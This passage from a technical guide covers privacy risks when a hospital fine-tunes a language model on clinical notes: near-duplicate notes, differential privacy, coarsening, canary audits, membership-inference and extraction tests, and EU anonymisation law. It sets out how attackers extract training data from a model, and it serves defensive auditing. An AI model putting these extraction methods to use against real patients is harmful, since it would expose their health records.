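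Both findings are bad news for the hospital. If its notes average 500 tokens, they contain 2.5 million tokens. The smaller Hubble dataset is 40,000 times larger, and fine-tuning is the last stage of training. The near-chance result for a single copy therefore does not apply to the hospital's model. The hospital could mix its notes with public medical text and train on the notes first, but it should not rely on the model forgetting them, because Borkar and colleagues found that later training on similar text can bring forgotten details back.

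### Differently coarsened copies of one note

Exact duplicates are easy to find, but a hospital is likely to have many near copies. Suppose five versions of the woman's note reach the training folder from different departments. One says "born in the 1980s" and another "aged 35–44", but the versions are otherwise much the same.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to the success of membership inference. They planted 100-token passages, along with altered copies, in the training data of four small models and compared the results with those from exact repetition. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

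If each of the other four versions differs from the first in 10% of its tokens, the five together have roughly the effect of:

1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 exact copies

The shared text, which may include her treatment, is then easier to memorise, although no version gives her birth date.

It is less clear whether thorough rewording solves the problem. Shilov and colleagues found values of only 0.13 to 0.34 for paraphrases, depending mainly on how many words the versions shared. But they warn that larger models may behave differently, and other studies suggest that they do. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that a document and its translation produce. The gradients were more alike in more capable models, so training on both texts was more like training on one text twice. That study did not measure privacy leaks, but Wei and colleagues did.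 They found that, at high levels of repetition, an attacker who knew only a person's name recovered more facts from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied paraphrases than from one trained on exact copies. Zhao and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage in training once on five different rewrites of each record instead of five times on a single rewrite.

Standard software for removing duplicates misses many near copies. A common rule removes repeated runs of 50 tokens, but two versions of a note that differ every 40 tokens have no such run in common. The hospital can do better because it knows where each note came from. Before removing patient numbers, it should use them and the admission dates to find the versions of each note and keep only one. It should then find passages repeated within one patient's notes, such as a pasted family history, and keep one copy of each. Phrases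 that appear in hundreds of patients' notes, such as "take with food", can stay.

The hospital should remove duplicates even if it trains with differential privacy. If the privacy guarantee covers one note at a time, two versions of the woman's note double her ε, however different their wording.

### Three designs for the hospital

The hospital can coarsen its notes and train normally, train with differential privacy on the original notes, or do both. In the table, we assume that the hospital has removed duplicates and that differential privacy protects each patient with ε = 1.

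| | Coarse notes, ordinary training | Original notes, private training | Coarse notes, private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact birth date | The notes cannot reveal it if every copy is coarse | A stranger's chance of guessing it rises to at most about 1 in 10,700 | The notes cannot reveal it if every copy is coarse |
| Details the detector missed | Exposed | Limited influence | Limited influence |
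| Presence in the data | No formal limit | At most 2.7% of members found at 1% false positives | The same limit |
| Usefulness | Loses the coarsened details | Probably learns little from 5,000 notes | Probably learns little, and loses the coarsened details |

Differentially private training alone can fail to protect details that appear in many people's records. If a consultant's mobile number appears in 800 patients' notes, the model can learn it without depending on any one patient's notes. Replacing the number with a placeholder prevents this.

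Coarsening may also help differentially private training retain slightly more useful information. A pattern involving "Fabry disease" might occur in only one patient's notes, but if the term is coarsened to "inherited metabolic disorder", the pattern might occur in 40 patients' notes and have some chance of surviving the noise. Nobody appears to have tested coarsening with private training on a language model.

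When the hospital combines coarsening with private training, it must coarsen each patient's notes without looking at anyone else's, because the privacy guarantee is based on comparing datasets that differ by one patient. If it chooses age bands by counting this year's patients, removing the woman could change the bands in thousands of other notes, and the accountant's ε would no longer cover the whole process. Replacing words that occur in only one patient's notes causes the same problem. The hospital can avoid it by choosing its bands and word lists from public statistics and medical dictionaries.

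For most uses, the hospital should coarsen its notes and remove duplicates, adding differentially private training only where a patient's presence in the data is itself a secret. This is the case for a metabolic clinic that wants to offer its model to the public. The clinic should train privately on coarse notes with an ε close to 1 for each patient, then check whether the result writes better letters than the base model. With 5,000 notes it may well not, and the clinic should then publish a tool based on the unmodified base model. Raising ε to 8 might make the trained model more useful, but the formal limit on membership inference would no longer be meaningful.

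## Testing a model before release

Whichever design the hospital chooses, it should attack the finished model itself before releasing it. The hospital knows every patient's details, so it can check whether each answer is correct, which most real attackers cannot do. The audit has to cover the whole process, including the software that coarsened the notes, because even a good hierarchy is no help if a raw copy of the notes also gets into the training data.

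### Planting canaries in the raw notes

The hospital can start by inventing 100 patients and adding their notes to its records before the coarsening step. Adding them afterwards would test how well the model memorises, but not whether the detector misses dates in pasted referral letters.

Each invented patient needs a name, a birth date, a postcode, a job and a rare fact such as an unusual drug. The hospital should choose these values at random, so that nobody can work out one from the others, and should imitate the formats and repetition of real notes. Invented drug names, like those Zhao and colleagues used, are almost impossible to guess, but a detector that relies on a drug dictionary may miss them. Real names of rare drugs test the detector more fairly, so a good audit includes both kinds of name.

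The canaries should stay in the model that the hospital releases. If the hospital removes them and retrains, it releases an untested model, and Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's details can expose other people's. But the model also learns false links from the randomly chosen drugs, which is a reason to keep the number of canaries small.

The hospital also needs to check that its attack works. It can train a separate model with the canaries' precise values left in place and run the attack on that model. If the attack cannot recover those values, its failure on the coarse notes is not evidence that generalising the values protected them.

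The way a canary presents its secret can affect whether a model later recalls it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, and gave each canary email a four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. When the training input showed the code, the models learned to copy it, and could fail to recall it when the input no longer showed it, even after many repetitions. When the training input hid the code, the models had to memorise it to include it, and could later recall it reliably.

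Suppose the hospital trains on pairs, with a doctor's notes as the input and the finished letter as the output. If each canary's drug appears in both, the audit may find no leak even though the model has memorised facts that appear only in letters. The result also suggests that the hospital should never coarsen the notes without coarsening the letters. The model would then have to produce "agalsidase" from "an enzyme treatment", which is much like having to supply a hidden code.

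Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing a model with the secret hidden, with it visible, and with a different secret in its place. If the prompt contains the different secret and the model still answers with the true one, the model is recalling it from training.

Canaries can also affect one another. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, canaries that appeared twice in training left a clear trace when others appeared up to 64 times, but none when every canary appeared twice. Canaries that appeared late in training could leave a stronger trace than ones that appeared earlier and more often. The hospital should therefore repeat its canaries about as often as real notes, spread them throughout training, and check that a second set gives similar results.

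### Holding out comparable patients

To test membership inference, the hospital needs real patients whose notes it keeps out of training. It should choose them at random and hold out all of each patient's notes, since a patient with even one note in the training data counts as a member.

Testing also requires removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it into two groups. Wang and colleagues explain that removing them afterwards makes the groups differ, and cite a case in which counting words was again enough to tell the groups apart, with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

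Coarsening can create the same problem. If the members' notes give a birth date as "1980s" and the non-members' notes say "14 March 1986", anyone can separate the two groups by looking for exact dates. Both sets of notes must go through the same software.

A simple check is to train a classifier to separate the groups from their text alone. Wang and colleagues trained several on 4,000 texts from each side of their split and tested them on 1,000 more from each. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. If the hospital's classifier does clearly better than that, the hospital needs a new split before it can trust any attack result.

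The tester should have the generalisation hierarchies, the rules for choosing levels and the base model, because a determined outsider might obtain all three. The hospital should then run the attacks separately as a stranger who knows only a name, as a neighbour who knows the patient's age, street and job, and as someone who holds the original note. A single combined result would hide the differences that Ronaghi and colleagues found between attackers who have public demographics and those who have an appointment reminder.

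### Completing text and answering questions

In a completion test, the tester types the start of a patient's note and checks whether the model continues with the secret. In a question test, the tester asks what the patient was treated for. The hospital needs both tests because a model can pass one and fail the other.

*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* tested several ways to extract personal details from models that had been fine-tuned on invented biographies and then trained to follow instructions. Some attributes were easier to extract than others. Better word-for-word memorisation did not necessarily lead to more leakage in chat, but models that were better at handling knowledge leaked more easily in chat, even when smaller. A hospital that switches to a more capable base model should therefore repeat the question test, even if the completion results have not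 changed.

Many tests check only the model's most probable next word. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that such tests leave around 90% of partly memorised training text unexplored. A model may have memorised almost every word of a passage but rank the true word second at one point, after which its answer no longer follows the passage. The tester should also sample many answers and rank the true value against alternatives, as in the exposure tests.

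### The numbers to ask for

For membership inference, the main result should be the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% and, if the test is large enough, 0.1%. For extraction, the main result should be the difference in success rate between the released model and one that never trained on the notes, reported separately for precise and coarse values.

To find out which patients are exposed, which an average cannot show, the hospital can fine-tune 20 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient's notes are in about ten of them. If the attack flags the woman in nine of the ten models trained on her note and in none of the others, she is at risk even if the average is low. Ten models without her note are too few to establish a low false-positive rate for her alone, so this method is better for finding vulnerable people than for measuring their exact risk.

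The hospital should also report how often an attack succeeds against the worst-off group. Suppose an attack finds 50 of 2,500 members, or 2%. If 15 of the 50 belong to a group of 25 patients with rare metabolic disorders, the rate for that group is 60%. The hospital should choose its groups, such as patients with rare diagnoses or many admissions, before it sees the results. Otherwise it may pick out a group that looks bad only by chance.

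### What a small test can rule out

Suppose the audit finds no leaks among 100 canaries. If each canary had an independent chance p of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

| Audit result | Highest leak rate at 95% confidence | Equivalent among 5,000 patients |
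|---|---|---|
| No leaks among 100 canaries | 3.0% | 150 |
| One leak among 100 canaries | 4.7% | 230 |
| No leaks among 300 canaries | 1.0% | 50 |
| No leaks among 3,000 canaries | 0.1% | 5 |

To show that the rate is below one patient in 5,000, the hospital would need about 15,000 canaries, three times the number of real notes it has. A canary audit can find leaks but cannot show that every patient is safe.

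These limits also assume that the canaries are independent and resemble real patients. Five secrets about each of 20 invented people do not make 100 independent tests, because a model that has memorised one fact about a person is more likely to have memorised the others. If all the canaries were in one training run, the hospital learns little about how much the results would vary between runs.

Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many non-members. With 1,000 of them and a true rate of 0.1%, the tester would expect one error, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If the tester sees one error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At a rate of 1%, the tester would expect ten errors, and after seeing ten could estimate the true rate at between about 0.5% and 1.8%. A hospital that can hold out only 1,000 patients should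 therefore rely on the result at 1% and treat the result at 0.1% as a rough indication.

### A list of suspects for each note

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure the risk for each document instead of reporting one success rate for all of them. The method lists people whom a document might describe and guarantees that the list includes the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It audits text rather than a model's weights, so the hospital would use it on the coarse notes before training.

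The tester first specifies an attacker, including the profiles of possible patients and the software that compares them with a note. For each note, the attacker gives every candidate a probability. The tester then takes n calibration notes, whose patients are known, and gives each note a score:

score = the attacker's probability for the true patient + the probabilities of everyone ranked higher

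If the attacker puts the true patient first with a probability of 50%, the score is 0.5. To miss the true patient at most a fraction α of the time, the tester sorts the scores and uses this one as the cutoff:

cutoff = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 calibration notes and α = 5%, the cutoff is the 96th smallest score. Suppose this cutoff is 0.9 and, for the woman's note, the attacker assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.04 to the four most likely candidates. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.94, so the list contains the first three people.

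Huang and colleagues tested the method on 1,268 court cases. For the version edited to protect quasi-identifiers, they set the probability at 95%. A document's level of risk depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with only basic information about each case was left with a median of all 1,268 candidates. The median fell to four with keywords from each case and to one with the case text.

A long list does not always mean that a document is safe. When the attacker with keywords used a language model to reduce each document to a few clues before searching, the median list grew from four people to 27 because the clues weakened the attack. Requiring more certainty also lengthens the list. In a related test with the same version of the cases, the median list for the same documents grew from one person at 90% certainty to four at 95% and 19 at 99%. A comparison of two products is fair only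 if both are tested with the same attacker and the same level of certainty.

The guarantee is an average over all documents, so a list with one name may be wrong more than 5% of the time. It also requires the calibration notes to be statistically similar to the new ones. When Huang and colleagues calibrated with an attacker who had ten blog posts by each author and then tested with one who had a single post, the lists included the true author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. The hospital therefore has to recalibrate whenever it changes the coarsening rules or the attacker. It can then send the notes with the shortest lists to a reviewer first.

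### The legal test in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to claim that a model is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how national authorities should assess such a claim when the developer trained the model on personal data. Two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in that data:

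- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they meant to

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant", and it treats a passed test as evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. Filtering the model's answers may help only against queries. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one.

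The developer should record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR continues to apply to it, so the hospital needs a legal basis for using or sharing it.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which contain the three criteria described earlier, also suggest a way to test whether an inference depends on a person's data. An auditor can produce one version of the output with that person's record and one without it, then compare what someone could infer from each. For a language model, this means comparing models trained with and without the woman's note.

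An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must be able to tell that it worked. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack infers the salaries of a company's employees but is reliable for only one of them. It does not count, because the attacker cannot tell which one. An attack that reliably flags a few patients may therefore matter more legally than one that flags many patients along with thousands of other people.

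The EDPB adopted these guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, the public consultation ran until 30 October. The final text may differ.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have added a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission wanted to change how the definition treats pseudonymised data, such as records with codes in place of names. The member states removed the change in a draft dated 20 February 2026. Their agreed negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the European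 Parliament, so the hospital should use the existing definition unless a new law replaces it.

### Why a k-anonymous training set is not enough

A developer cannot show that a model is anonymous just by showing that its training notes are 10-anonymous, because a group can still give away its members' diagnosis, as with the ten patients who all had Fabry disease. The EDPB's draft shows that this can happen even in a table that only counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and partial postcode. A model trained on such data could reveal the same pattern in its answers.

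Free text also contains clues outside the fields that the developer listed. Boutet and colleagues protect words unique to one patient, which they compare to k-anonymity with k set to 2. But if the software checks one word at a time, a combination of common words could still be unique to one patient.

Finally, the hospital calculates k-anonymity for the notes it intends to use. If the training software read the wrong folder, the calculation would still be correct, but the model might have memorised the woman's exact birth date. Testing the model could reveal the mistake.

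### Signs of failure and how to respond

Whenever the hospital retrains the model to fix leaks, it should test the new model with new canaries. Otherwise, it may fix only the leaks it has already found.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The attack cannot recover canaries left precise on purpose | The attack is too weak | Improve the attack before drawing any conclusion |
| The model gives a canary's exact birth date | The detector missed a copy, or raw notes reached training | Search the training files for the date, fix the fault and retrain from the base model |
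| The model gives the date only when the prompt contains it | Copying from the prompt | Repeat the test with the date hidden and with a false date |
| True dates rank higher than their ten-year bands can explain | Another detail narrows the band, such as a school-leaving year | Coarsen that detail in every note and retrain |
| Names and dates stay hidden, but rare drugs leak | The rules cover only identifiers | Add drugs and diagnoses to the hierarchies and retrain |
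| Completion tests find nothing, but questions reveal a diagnosis | The model links the fact to the person without having memorised the wording | Treat it as a leak, coarsen the diagnosis and anything that implies it, and retrain |
| The attack works equally well on a model that never trained on the notes | Guessing, or facts the base model already knew | Report the difference between the models, and consider another base model if it knows real patients' details |
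| Extraction fails, but membership inference succeeds | Distinctive wording, repeated notes or too many training passes | Remove duplicates and rare words, train for fewer passes, or use differential privacy if presence is secret |
| A classifier separates members from non-members without using the model | The groups are not comparable | Remove duplicates, split again at random and coarsen both groups in the same way |
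| The average is low, but one group has a high rate | Rare conditions, or many notes per patient | Use broader values for all patients, limit the notes per patient, or keep the model internal |
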